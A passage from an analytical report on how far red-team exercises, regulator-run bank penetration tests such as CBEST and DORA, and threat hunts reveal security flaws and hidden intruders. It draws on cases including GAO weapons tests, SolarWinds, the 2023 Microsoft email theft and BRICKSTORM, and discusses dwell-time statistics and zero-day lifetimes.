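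In November 2024, CISA (2024) published lessons from another exercise, at a critical infrastructure organisation. The team gained control of a server that manages the organisation's accounts and of a dashboard for its industrial equipment. The organisation had asked for the exercise, according to CISA's full account, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. Two published cases, one from an organisation that volunteered, can show what a red team is able to do but not how often red teams succeed.

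### Weapons that testers took over in a day

US weapons programmes provide a larger sample. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed reports of cyber tests that the Defense Department ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in the later stages of development. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to stop the weapon from carrying out its mission.

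One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it within a day. Another team obtained an administrator's password in nine seconds. Others took over the operators' terminals and watched what they were doing, or copied 100 gigabytes of data. The teams mostly used simple tools, some free to download. Some programmes did better, and one system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could physically reach the equipment.

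A Defense Department test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because an adversary who can spend months or years on a target doesn't care whether getting a password takes hours or days. This is true of a patient state, but the times are still informative about weaker attackers, since a system that two people can break into in a day would not keep out a criminal gang.

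Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. In one test, the alarm detected the team's activity, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another, the team forced a system to restart and the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal.

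GAO also found evidence about repairs, because some teams tested systems that others had tested before. In one case, the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws an earlier assessment had found, and the new team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being implemented. In a second case, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had already reported. Two test reports can't establish a repair rate for the whole department, but in both cases the programme had gained little from the earlier testing.

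Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. They pointed to the security measures they had installed, but GAO reported that test teams routinely defeated such measures because programmes had set them up badly. One system, for example, gave users different access rights, but an ordinary user could read an administrator's password because it did not encrypt internal messages.

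Officials whose systems had done badly in tests questioned whether the tests were realistic. Some complained that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have (called "concessions" by ABS and also known as "granted privileges"). Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, replied that this help makes up for limits on time and money that testers face and real adversaries don't.

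The officials' objection is reasonable for an amateur attacker, who would probably never see the design documents, but much weaker for a foreign intelligence service, whose work includes stealing them. Even so, the NSA's reply holds only if the service could obtain what the testers received, and somebody has to judge that for each item.

The other limits of the tests made them easier to withstand than a real attack. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Some teams could not attack the contractor's corporate network or use classified networks. The teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and they looked for the easiest way in rather than every way in. GAO concluded that the flaws the department knew about were probably a fraction of the total. A successful attack under these limits is strong evidence that security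 is inadequate. However, the findings describe the systems when they were tested, and a programme may have repaired some of the flaws before its weapon entered service.

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General has examined more widely whether the flaws that red teams find get fixed. Its *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) revisited an earlier audit. According to the defence news site Defense One (2020), the earlier audit found that problems reported by red teams often went unfixed, and the follow-up, eight years later, found the department's approach haphazard. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, agreed to revise its main instruction on red teams to require units to address the flaws and report what they had done, which the instruction apparently had not required before.

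DoD OIG lists four of the follow-up's recommendations as open. One is that US Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Latin America, rank its unrepaired flaws by risk, deal with the most dangerous immediately and put the others on an approved plan. The other three are that the department work out how many red teams it needs, how to train them and which tools to give them.

DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) was about what weapons programmes did about flaws found in cyber tests, so it might have shown whether fixing 1 flaw in 20 was typical. However, the inspector general's office classified its January 2020 memorandum on the audit as a termination.

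### How regulators test banks

Bank regulators have more power than the Pentagon's testers to insist on repairs. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have since 2014 run CBEST, a programme in which hired attackers test the live systems of important banks, insurers and financial market infrastructures such as clearing houses. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

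The European Union has a similar system called TIBER-EU, a framework for staged attacks drawn up by the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for selected financial firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, these firms must carry out a test at least every three years, and the ECB is the test authority for the banks it classes as significant. The ECB announced changes to match the law in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), and the detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

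Both systems base their scenarios on threat intelligence, which is research into who might attack a particular firm and how. They divide the work in slightly different ways:

| | CBEST | DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the targets | The regulator names the business services, the firm proposes the systems behind them, and they agree what the attackers should try to do | The firm selects its critical functions, and the authority approves the scope |
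| Who chooses the scenarios | An outside intelligence company writes them, the regulator comments, and the firm approves them | An outside intelligence company proposes them, the head of the firm's control team picks at least three, and the authority approves the report containing them |
| Who attacks | An accredited outside company | Outside testers or the firm's own, with outsiders at least every third test |
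| How long it takes | About 14 weeks for the testing phase | At least 12 weeks of attack |
| Who sees the results | The firm and the regulator, and the public in an anonymous summary of many tests | The firm, including its defenders, and the authority |

In both systems, only a small control team at the firm knows about the test while it is running. If the authorities agree, the team can also help attackers who get stuck, so that they have time to test the later stages. Requiring this agreement should prevent some of the arguments about realism that GAO heard.

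Scenarios based on intelligence, like all adversary emulation, leave out methods that nobody has detected. The European Commission lets firms make one of the scenarios forward-looking and even fictional, so that scenario can include an attack nobody has yet recorded.

The firm also hires the people who test it, so it has some influence over how hard they try. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* asks testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning its defenders or pressing for a favourable report. But testers who report a client may lose its business. In the EU, the firm still chooses its testers, although the authority can reject any who do not meet its standards.

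CBEST is not a pass-or-fail test, so firms have less reason to hide a bad result. The testers must also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources, which reduces the risk that managers will overestimate their security because an attack failed.

After the attack, the attackers and defenders go through it together, step by step. The firm then writes a repair plan and agrees it with the regulator. The Bank of England tracks the work for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary, and the firm formally confirms when it has finished each action. The EU's rules require a root cause analysis for every finding, so a firm that finds a password in a shared folder has to delete the file and also explain why people keep passwords there. Banks therefore have, at least on paper, the follow-up that the Defense Department lacked.

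### The same weaknesses every year

Firms' individual reports stay private, so outsiders have to rely on the regulators' annual summaries. At first, even these went to a limited audience. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), for example, was a letter to the executives responsible for cyber security, and drew on over 400 findings from tests of 20 firms. The FCA later announced that the regulators were publishing the annual report in full for the first time.

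The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, covers 13 assessments. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or an insider abusing their access. The weaknesses they exploited were much the same as those in the *2024 CBEST Thematic* and *2023 CBEST Thematic*.

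| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Left where many employees could find them | Weak, or stored as plain text | Weak, or kept in spreadsheets and open folders |
| Access rights | More than people and programs needed | Too broad, with shared administrator accounts | Too broad, especially for administrators and programs |
| Separation within networks | Too little | Too little, including between development and live systems | Too little, including between development and live systems |
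| Detection | Too few logs, or logs not kept long enough | Poorly tuned alarms, and thefts of data missed | Poorly tuned alarms, and thefts of data missed |
| Staff | Too much technical detail in job advertisements and on social media | Open to deception | Open to deception, including at helpdesks |

The regulators acknowledge that weaknesses recur. In 2023 they called weaknesses in corporate networks a recurring issue, and in 2024 they wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. In 2025 they warned that quick fixes often leave the underlying problem in place, and blamed recurring flaws on problems such as poor records of equipment and weak supervision of suppliers. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* presented the 2024 results as a sign that basic gaps persist even in the world's most heavily regulated institutions.

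One possible sign of progress is in how firms gather and use threat intelligence. They scored relatively badly on this in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 most rated it as their strongest area. However, the scores start as self-assessments, which the intelligence company then reviews and challenges, and each year's report covers a different set of assessments. Better threat intelligence scores also don't show that it has become harder for attackers to get in.

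### From a finding to better security

Red team results improve security only if the organisation fixes what the team found and the fixes last. Böhme and Félegyházi's model of when to stop testing assumes that the defender closes every weakness a test reveals. A defender that fixed only 1 flaw in 20, as one weapons programme did, would need 20 successful tests on average to close one weakness. At that rate, almost any money spent on further tests would be better spent on repairs.

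Somebody also has to check that repairs work, because a record of them isn't enough. The programme with 19 open flaws had a solution and a contractor who was supposed to install it, so its managers could easily have believed the problem was solved. They learned that it wasn't because a second team attacked the system. The Bank of England recommends checking that a repair has reduced the firm's exposure, not merely that it is in place. However, the firm itself gives the official confirmation that ends a CBEST repair, and the annual summaries don't report how many repairs worked when tested later.

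Even a successful retest shows only that the flaws it checked are gone. The team that found them is well placed to check them, but defenders may learn to recognise a familiar team, as defenders at the federal agency had with their in-house testers. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers from one CBEST to the next, and the regulators will question firms that do not. Changing testers makes a test more likely to find something new, but makes results harder to compare. If a new team takes twice as long to get in, the firm's security may have improved or the team may be less skilled.

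It is even harder to judge from the published findings whether banks as a whole have become more secure. The 2021 letter covered about 20 findings per firm, while the 2025 report counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A finding is a weakness and a tactic is a step in an attack, so the higher figure doesn't show that security got worse. The summaries also list common weaknesses without reporting how many firms had each one.

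The same weaknesses could appear every year even if the tests were working well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank cuts the number of accounts with weak passwords from 500 to 50. A red team may need only one such account, so reports from before and after the change could both list weak passwords, even though the bank had fixed 90 per cent of them. Or suppose regulators test 13 of a country's 65 large firms each year, choosing different firms each time, and every firm fixes everything the test finds. Each of the first five reports would cover 13 firms that had not been tested before, so all five might list the same flaws.

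Firms that have not had a test can use repeated findings to learn which weaknesses attackers are likely to exploit in their own systems. The findings can also stop managers from buying elaborate defences while passwords are stored in open folders. The Bank of England describes basic security as a continuous effort because staff and equipment change constantly, so good habits need maintenance. In 2023, it also found that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers. At some firms, the defenders drove the testers out before they could affect important services. The outcome of a CBEST assessment is therefore not always predictable, which makes it more useful as a measurement.

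Critics can reply that the regulators could have predicted most of these findings without paying anyone to attack a bank. The explanation that each year's firms are new to testing also becomes less convincing over time. CBEST has run for more than a decade, and the advice about changing testers makes sense only if firms are tested more than once. If firms still fail in the same ways in their second or third test, they are not learning much from testing.

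The published evidence cannot settle this dispute, but regulators could probably do much to settle it by publishing how many of a firm's findings had also appeared in its previous test. The objection is stronger against the weapons programmes, where testers found the same flaws still open on a second visit. The federal agency has the best record of repairs, perhaps because the red team that broke in stayed for three months to help.

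None of these exercises shows how well an organisation would withstand an intelligence service once the organisation had fixed its ordinary weaknesses. A state would also be able to compromise any weapon that a team can compromise with simple tools. CISA's team was imitating a state, but it took over the agency's Windows network with the help of passwords that nobody had changed for more than eight years. The team didn't need more advanced methods, so the exercise could not show whether the agency would have stopped an attacker who used them.

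## How well do hunts find intruders who are already inside?

The federal agency that failed to detect CISA's red team for five months could have missed a real spy for just as long, and another staged attack would not have shown whether one was there. Hunts find intruders, including some who had been inside for years, but it is much harder to establish how many they miss.

### How a hunt works

Hunters begin by collecting records. Computers can log which programs ran and who started them, network equipment can log which machines exchanged data, and login systems can log who signed in, when and from where. They then compare these records with known traces, such as a file or an internet address that investigators have linked to an intruder elsewhere. The comparison is quick, but it finds only intruders who leave one of these known traces.

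Hunters also look for behaviour that seems out of place, whether or not anyone has seen it before. CyberDefenders describes a typical intrusion as a chain of events, such as an unusual login, a new automatic task and then a connection to an unfamiliar address. Each event may have an innocent explanation on its own, so hunters have to piece the chain together from the records of several systems.

They also need to know what is normal for the organisation, which can take a lot of work. Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps* analyses the compromise assessments that the Russian security company carried out in 2025. In every assessment that uncovered an incident, its analysts found remote-control tools and standard system programs of the kind intruders misuse. Administrators use the same tools every day, so finding one does not prove an intrusion. The analysts had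 to work out who was allowed to run each tool, from which machine and for what purpose.

Hunts depend on the records an organisation has kept, and many organisations delete their logs after one to three months. Kaspersky found gaps in the organisation's list of equipment in a quarter of its assessments, and hunters are unlikely to search a server that isn't listed. Hunters can sometimes find evidence of an intrusion without logs, because files and settings on a machine can preserve traces for years. Kaspersky's analysts had to collect this evidence in about 59 per cent of cases, often because the logs were gone.

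### A hunt that found nothing

CISA (2025) describes in detail a hunt that found no evidence of malicious activity (advisory AA25-212A). An unnamed critical infrastructure organisation had invited CISA to check whether an intruder had been in its network. CISA's team, helped by US Coast Guard analysts, listed known attacker behaviours and looked for signs of them on the organisation's computers, network and industrial control systems.

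The team could not search for everything on its list, partly because the organisation's logging was too weak. Logs from employees' workstations never reached the central system where analysts could search them. The logs also left out details of the commands people had run, and the organisation did not keep logs long enough to search past activity thoroughly. It had no description of normal activity to compare the logs with.

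These gaps mattered most for the attackers who are hardest to catch. CISA notes that sophisticated attackers sign in with real employees' accounts and use the organisation's own software. Such intruders may never set off an alarm, and the only way to notice them is to compare detailed records with normal behaviour, which the team could not do properly.

The records were also least complete where CISA found the weakness it ranked most serious. Many workstations shared administrator passwords, which the organisation stored in readable files. With the organisation's permission, the team used one of these passwords to sign in to a workstation and then connect to another. An intruder who found the files could have done the same. The central system never received the workstation login records that would have contained the evidence, so the team could not tell whether anyone had done so.

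The clean result therefore shows only that the team found no trace, in the records that existed, of the behaviour it was able to look for. This is reasonable evidence against a careless criminal who leaves recognisable files behind. It is weak evidence against a state group using stolen passwords, because the search had little chance of finding one, and weaker still against anyone who left before the oldest surviving log began. CISA carefully wrote that it "did not identify evidence" of an intruder, but a busy manager could easily read this as a statement that there was none.

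The hunt was still useful because the team found faults that a penetration tester might have found, including a path from an ordinary office workstation to the network that controls physical equipment. CISA also recommended keeping fuller logs for longer in a separate central store. If the organisation follows this advice and a second hunt also finds no intruder, that result will be considerably stronger evidence than the first.

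### Warnings that nobody connected

An investigation can reach the wrong verdict even when the records contain a trace of an intruder and somebody notices it. In December 2020, the American software company SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had hidden a backdoor in Orion, a product that thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. At least two organisations had noticed something odd and investigated it before the disclosure.

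Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had spotted unusual traffic from a server running SolarWinds' Orion software about six months before the campaign was disclosed in December 2020. The department called in experienced outside investigators, including the security company Mandiant, but they did not recognise that the server was part of a much wider intrusion. FireEye, Mandiant's parent company at the time, helped to expose the campaign that December after discovering the same intruders in its own network.

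Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, noticed a strange connection from its own Orion server on 29 September 2020. Six days later, its software blocked an attempt to run a malicious program there. Staff isolated the server, investigated, concluded that the attack had failed and told SolarWinds. They thought it was a one-off incident until SolarWinds made its announcement more than two months later. The company's account should be treated with some caution because it describes the success of its own product, but the company also admitted that it had misjudged the incident.

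Each organisation investigated one of its own servers, but the cause lay with a supplier and affected many other customers. SolarWinds was better placed to connect the warnings because it had heard from Palo Alto Networks and, according to Wired, from the Justice Department's investigators. However, its engineers could not find a flaw that explained what the department had seen. To detect an intruder, hunters must therefore recognise what a trace means as well as notice it. Victims can help each other interpret traces by sharing findings, but victims of espionage are often reluctant to discuss what happened to them.

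### The theft of American officials' email

In June 2023, staff at the US State Department investigated a doubtful alarm and uncovered a major email theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, reconstructed the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that a group linked to China had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had stolen a signing key from Microsoft, which let it forge the digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof of identity.

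The State Department's analysts had built their own alarm for unusual access to mailboxes, called Big Yellow Taxi. It had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been innocent, but they investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail.

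CISA hunters were already at the State Department, on a routine engagement the department had requested, when the department detected the intrusion. State told the FBI that the intruders had accessed its official mailboxes from 13 June, and its analysts noticed the first anomalies on 15 June. It would be unfair to count this as a failure by the hunters, who would have had to examine the right log within a couple of days. Hunts are poorly suited to catching quick thefts. If an organisation hunts once a quarter and an intruder arrives at a random time, the next hunt begins about six weeks later on average, by which time an intruder who came to copy a file has probably done so.

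The Commerce Department, by contrast, had not bought the log. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June, and records Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better log for Commerce, but it covered only activity from that point on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries, so even a highly skilled hunter could not have recovered them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same problem when it tried to check Microsoft's account of earlier activity against British victims.

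### What stayed unexplained

Microsoft had not noticed the theft of its key, which it had created in 2016 and planned to retire in 2021, but the retirement was delayed. After learning of the theft, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and assigned teams to investigate each one. Nine months later, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. No one could rule out that the group had taken other keys at the same time.

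Even the start date of the email theft is uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

In September 2023, Microsoft published a more reassuring account, saying that the group had probably found the key in a file that a system saved when it crashed. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but it did not correct the account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. A victim's explanation of a breach may therefore be only a guess, and there is usually no panel with access to the evidence that can check it for outsiders.

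The discovery also depended heavily on how the thieves behaved. They used the key to read the email of a customer who happened to keep the right log and watch it. If they had saved the key for a crisis, Microsoft might still not know about the theft. A thief who had copied a company's model weights would never need to touch its systems again.

Microsoft thinks an earlier break-in by the same group, in 2021, probably led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence that it did. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020, and believes the group had compromised the laptop of an Affirmed engineer before Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network. The Board criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the compromised laptop before allowing it to connect, and said the case exposed gaps in how Microsoft assessed the companies it bought.

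### Intruders who outlast the records

The email thieves spent weeks in some mailboxes. Other state groups stay much longer, often on equipment that hunters do not examine. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at American law firms, technology companies and providers of online software and business services. The report attributes them to a group with suspected links to China. The intruders installed a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM and went undetected for an average of 393 days.

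The group favoured specialised network appliances, such as firewalls and the systems that manage virtual computers. These usually cannot run the monitoring software that organisations install on laptops and servers. Security teams often leave them out of central logging, and sometimes out of the inventory. A hunter could therefore examine every laptop thoroughly, correctly find nothing wrong, and still miss the intruder.

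In many cases, the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so Mandiant could not establish how they had got in. A company that keeps logs for 90 days may still be able to find and remove an intruder on day 393, because the intruder is still active on its network, but it cannot reconstruct the first ten months of the intrusion. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that standard 90-day retention leaves victims unable to determine the full extent of an intrusion. They may have to assume that everything the intruder could reach was stolen, and tell their customers so.

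Known traces were less useful than usual for finding this group. Yoder and colleagues never saw it use the same internet address or the same copy of the program against two victims, so a list of traces from one victim would not have exposed the group at the next. The intruders also reacted to investigations. At one organisation, they installed a new copy after the search for them had begun and set it to stay silent for several months. A hunt for suspicious connections during those months would have missed it.

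In several other cases, the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups. Backups were one of the better places to look because they preserve a machine's contents from a particular day and intruders may not be able to alter them. Mandiant knew of several customers who had discovered BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for features common to different versions of the program.

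Yoder and colleagues published this guidance in September 2025, and it probably helped many defenders. But according to CyberScoop, a group that overlaps with these attackers had by then replaced BRICKSTORM with a program that is harder to detect. An organisation could have scanned for BRICKSTORM that month, found none and still had the group in its network. Yoder and colleagues had anticipated this problem in general terms and advised hunters to concentrate on behaviour, which is harder for an intruder to change than a file.

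Discoveries continued after the publicity. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Volexity had found BRICKSTORM on another victim's file storage system in September 2025. The intruders had exploited a flaw that the system's maker did not fix until March 2026. Volexity calls the group VerdantBamboo, while Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike use three other names for groups that overlap with it. A hunter who wants a full list of known traces has to collect them from all four companies and decide which ones belong to the same group.

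The longest stay the US government has publicly described is longer than any of these. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt American critical infrastructure in a crisis, so it had no need for conspicuous theft in the meantime. It relied heavily on real accounts and on software already on the networks. CISA's hunters were later unable to search properly for these methods at the critical infrastructure organisation with the weak logs.

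### What hired hunters turn up

The cases above are the ones that governments and security companies chose to describe. Kaspersky's figures for 2025 give a broader picture of what compromise assessments find. Of the incidents its analysts discovered, 30.8 per cent had lasted more than three months, as had 52 per cent of the severe ones. The oldest had lasted about four years.

Kaspersky reports both that 52 per cent of severe incidents had gone unnoticed for over 90 days and that 52 per cent of incidents unnoticed for that long were severe. These can both be true if severe incidents and long-unnoticed ones were about equally common, and Kaspersky's other figures suggest that each made up roughly 30 per cent of the total.

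In the four-year case, analysts found in May 2025 that three of a client's most important servers, which control who can sign in to the network, had been running a cryptocurrency-mining program since the summer of 2021. The program had spread through a flaw whose fix had been available since 2017. The case is better evidence of how little some organisations monitor than of how well intruders hide, because mining uses a victim's computing power continuously and Kaspersky recognised the files as part of a known criminal campaign. An organisation that missed the program for four years would also have missed an intruder who took more care to hide.

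Hunters did better than the alarms partly because they examined evidence that was already there. In 35.9 per cent of incidents, the client's security tools had produced a warning, but nobody had declared an incident. In 60.7 per cent, the tools had given no clear alert, sometimes because the client had set them up badly or let them go out of date. A compromise assessment can also find skilled intruders. In one, analysts searched the working memory of several critical servers and found a sophisticated program that had left few traces on disk. They found it by matching known patterns, so this does not show how they would fare against a program that nobody had seen before.

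The reasons that clients gave for ordering an assessment make a difference to what the analysts found:

| Reason for the assessment | Share of requests | Severe incidents | Medium | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audit | 56% | 27.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| Report to an authority | 19% | 30.0% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Check after a known incident | 17% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 33.4% |
| Purchase of another company | 9% | 28.6% | 42.8% | 28.6% |

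Kaspersky infers, with "medium confidence", that regular assessments reduce severe incidents. It sells assessments, and the table has a simpler explanation. Organisations that have just suffered a break-in are likely to have weaker security than others, and the attackers may have left more behind. One medium-sized company had dealt with an intrusion and asked Kaspersky to check for anything else. The analysts found several more ways in, on machines the first investigation had not covered. This case is a good argument for an assessment after a break-in, but it does not show that annual assessments prevent them.

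The clients also do not represent organisations in general. About 71 per cent of the incidents occurred in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa, and the rest in the Asia-Pacific region and former Soviet countries. Government bodies accounted for 29 per cent and education for 19 per cent. Many clients presumably had some reason to worry, or a regulator who required an assessment. Kaspersky also defines an incident broadly. The largest category, at 12.4 per cent, was passwords found in leaked collections, which does not prove that anybody has used them. The percentages are shares of the incidents that analysts found, so they do not measure what proportion of organisations have an intruder or how many intruders the analysts missed.

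### Why dwell times make defenders look better than they are

The best-known measure of how quickly defenders find intruders is the median dwell time in Mandiant's yearly summary of its investigations. Dwell time is how long an intruder is present before somebody discovers the intrusion. In the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained remote technical jobs under false identities.

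The overall median depends heavily on the mix of cases. Criminals who lock a victim's files for ransom have to reveal themselves to be paid, and in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. These cases lower the median even though the defenders did not detect the intrusion themselves. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to a greater number of espionage and North Korean cases, so it does not necessarily mean that defenders became slower. For an organisation worried about foreign spies, 122 days is a better starting point than 14.

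Even 122 days is a figure for spies who got caught. Suppose that ten spies break into ten organisations. Six of the victims discover the intruder after 10 days, and the other four never do. The median dwell time that the victims report is 10 days, and nothing in that number reveals that four spies are still at work. In this example, the median would be 10 days even if somebody could count all ten cases, because most of the spies were caught quickly. But as the number of undiscovered spies grows, the reported figure stays the same while the truth gets much worse:

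| Invented cases | Reported median | Reported average | True median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 found after 10 days, 4 never found | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 6 found after 10 days, 7 never found | 10 days | 10 days | Never found |
| 6 found after 10 days, 7 found after 400 days | 400 days | 220 days | 400 days |

In the second row, the typical spy is never caught, but the reported figures are the same as in the first row. The third row shows the same thirteen break-ins after the victims start hunting properly. They now find every intruder, and the reported median dwell time is forty times higher. A rise in reported dwell time can therefore mean that organisations are finding more intruders, and a fall can mean that they have stopped finding the ones who hide best. Without an estimate of how many intruders remain undiscovered, neither change shows how well hunts work.

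Figures on who discovered the intrusion are somewhat more informative. In 2025, victims first detected the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 per cent the year before. An outsider told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers did in 14 per cent. Excluding the cases the attackers announced, victims made about 60 per cent of the discoveries. In the other 40 per cent, an outsider found the intruder before the organisation's own alarms and hunts did. This counts misses directly, but it includes only intruders whom someone else noticed. It also covers only organisations that hired Mandiant, so it may leave out companies that dealt with an intrusion themselves.

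Measuring how often hunts succeed requires someone to know beforehand what there is to find. CISA ran a small test of this kind after the theft of the officials' email. It copied the way the intruders had collected messages and checked what this left in the logs. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, CISA concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in the log that the State Department had paid for, so anyone with that log could detect similar thefts. The test covered only one method of theft and one log, and CISA could not reproduce the forged passes because it did not have the stolen key. The result is still firmer evidence about detection than any dwell time.

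Penetration tests also leave traces for hunters to find, although usually by accident. In 12 per cent of cases, Kaspersky's analysts had trouble telling an attacker's traces from those of an authorised test, often because the testers had not cleaned up or kept proper notes. It is mildly encouraging that the analysts found the test traces at all. But Kaspersky advises against running a penetration test during a compromise assessment, because the test distracts the analysts and causes false alarms. An organisation that wants the clearest answer about whether a real intruder is present may therefore have to test its hunters at another time.

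## What can nation-state attackers do that test teams cannot?

An organisation can stage an attack to find out whether its threat hunters notice an intruder, but the testers must work within a contract, a deadline and the law, while a foreign intelligence service need not. If the service could use a method that the testers could not, the testers' failure to get in is little evidence that the service would fail too.

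### Years against weeks

Weaknesses come and go as an organisation replaces equipment, hires people and makes mistakes, so an attacker who can wait gets more chances. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a network has a brief opening at random about once every two years. A twelve-week test, the minimum under the EU's rules for financial firms, has about an 11 per cent chance of coinciding with an opening. An attacker who watches for five years has about a 92 per cent chance of seeing one, even if they are no more skilled than the testers.

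Patience also makes an attacker harder to notice. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND studied how to protect model weights, gives the example of the SolarWinds campaign in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor, and the intruders picked out more than 200 for closer attention. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks before contacting the intruders, who had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them. Testers who did nothing for two weeks would use up a sixth of a twelve-week test.

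### Flaws that only the attacker knows

A zero-day can get an attacker past a defender who has installed every available fix. Testers can look for zero-days too, but states have more ways of getting them. Nevo points to Chinese regulations that require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report flaws to the government, with severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. A capable attacker can also learn of flaws before a fix exists by breaking into the channels researchers use to report them to software makers.

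A stock of zero-days is expensive to maintain. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long each flaw will remain usable. States can also use flaws that a tester would set aside. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that an intelligence organisation probably has the engineers and mathematicians to combine several minor or awkward flaws into one working attack. Less capable groups may have to wait for a flaw they can use immediately.

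*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, RAND, 2017) estimates how long zero-days stay secret. It uses data on 207 exploits (working ways of using a flaw) from 2002 to 2016, supplied by a private research group that served as a stand-in for a nation-state. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so it uses a method that medical researchers use to estimate survival while some patients are still alive. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

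Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed such long lifetimes in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. He put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three, but even one year is longer than almost any test.

Ablon also measured how often outsiders found one of the group's flaws and made it public. Herr and colleagues asked a similar question about flaws that people had reported to software makers, and found higher rates:

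| | RAND's private stock | Harvard's public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 | More than 2,600, all but a few rated high or critical |
| Software | About 60% closed-source, meaning that outsiders cannot read the code | Open-source: Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and it becomes public | Two different parties report the same flaw, usually before a fix is out |
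| Share rediscovered | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years | 12.7% overall, including 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android |

The rates differ mainly because the studies looked at different flaws and different finders. The private group collected flaws a state might use, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people chose to report, sometimes for a reward. Researchers who report flaws follow each other's work and often look in the same places, so they are likely to find the same ones. Any two finders could produce a match in the Harvard data, whatever their skill, but a match in RAND's data required the public to find a flaw that a state-like group was keeping secret.

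Neither rate is precise. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes RAND's dataset as small and possibly unusual, and Herr and colleagues calculate that only about 127 of the flaws in it may have had accurate dates. RAND's 5.7 per cent also looks low for an average year, given that a quarter of the flaws became public within eighteen months. The figure is a median across years, so a few years in which many flaws became public barely affect it.

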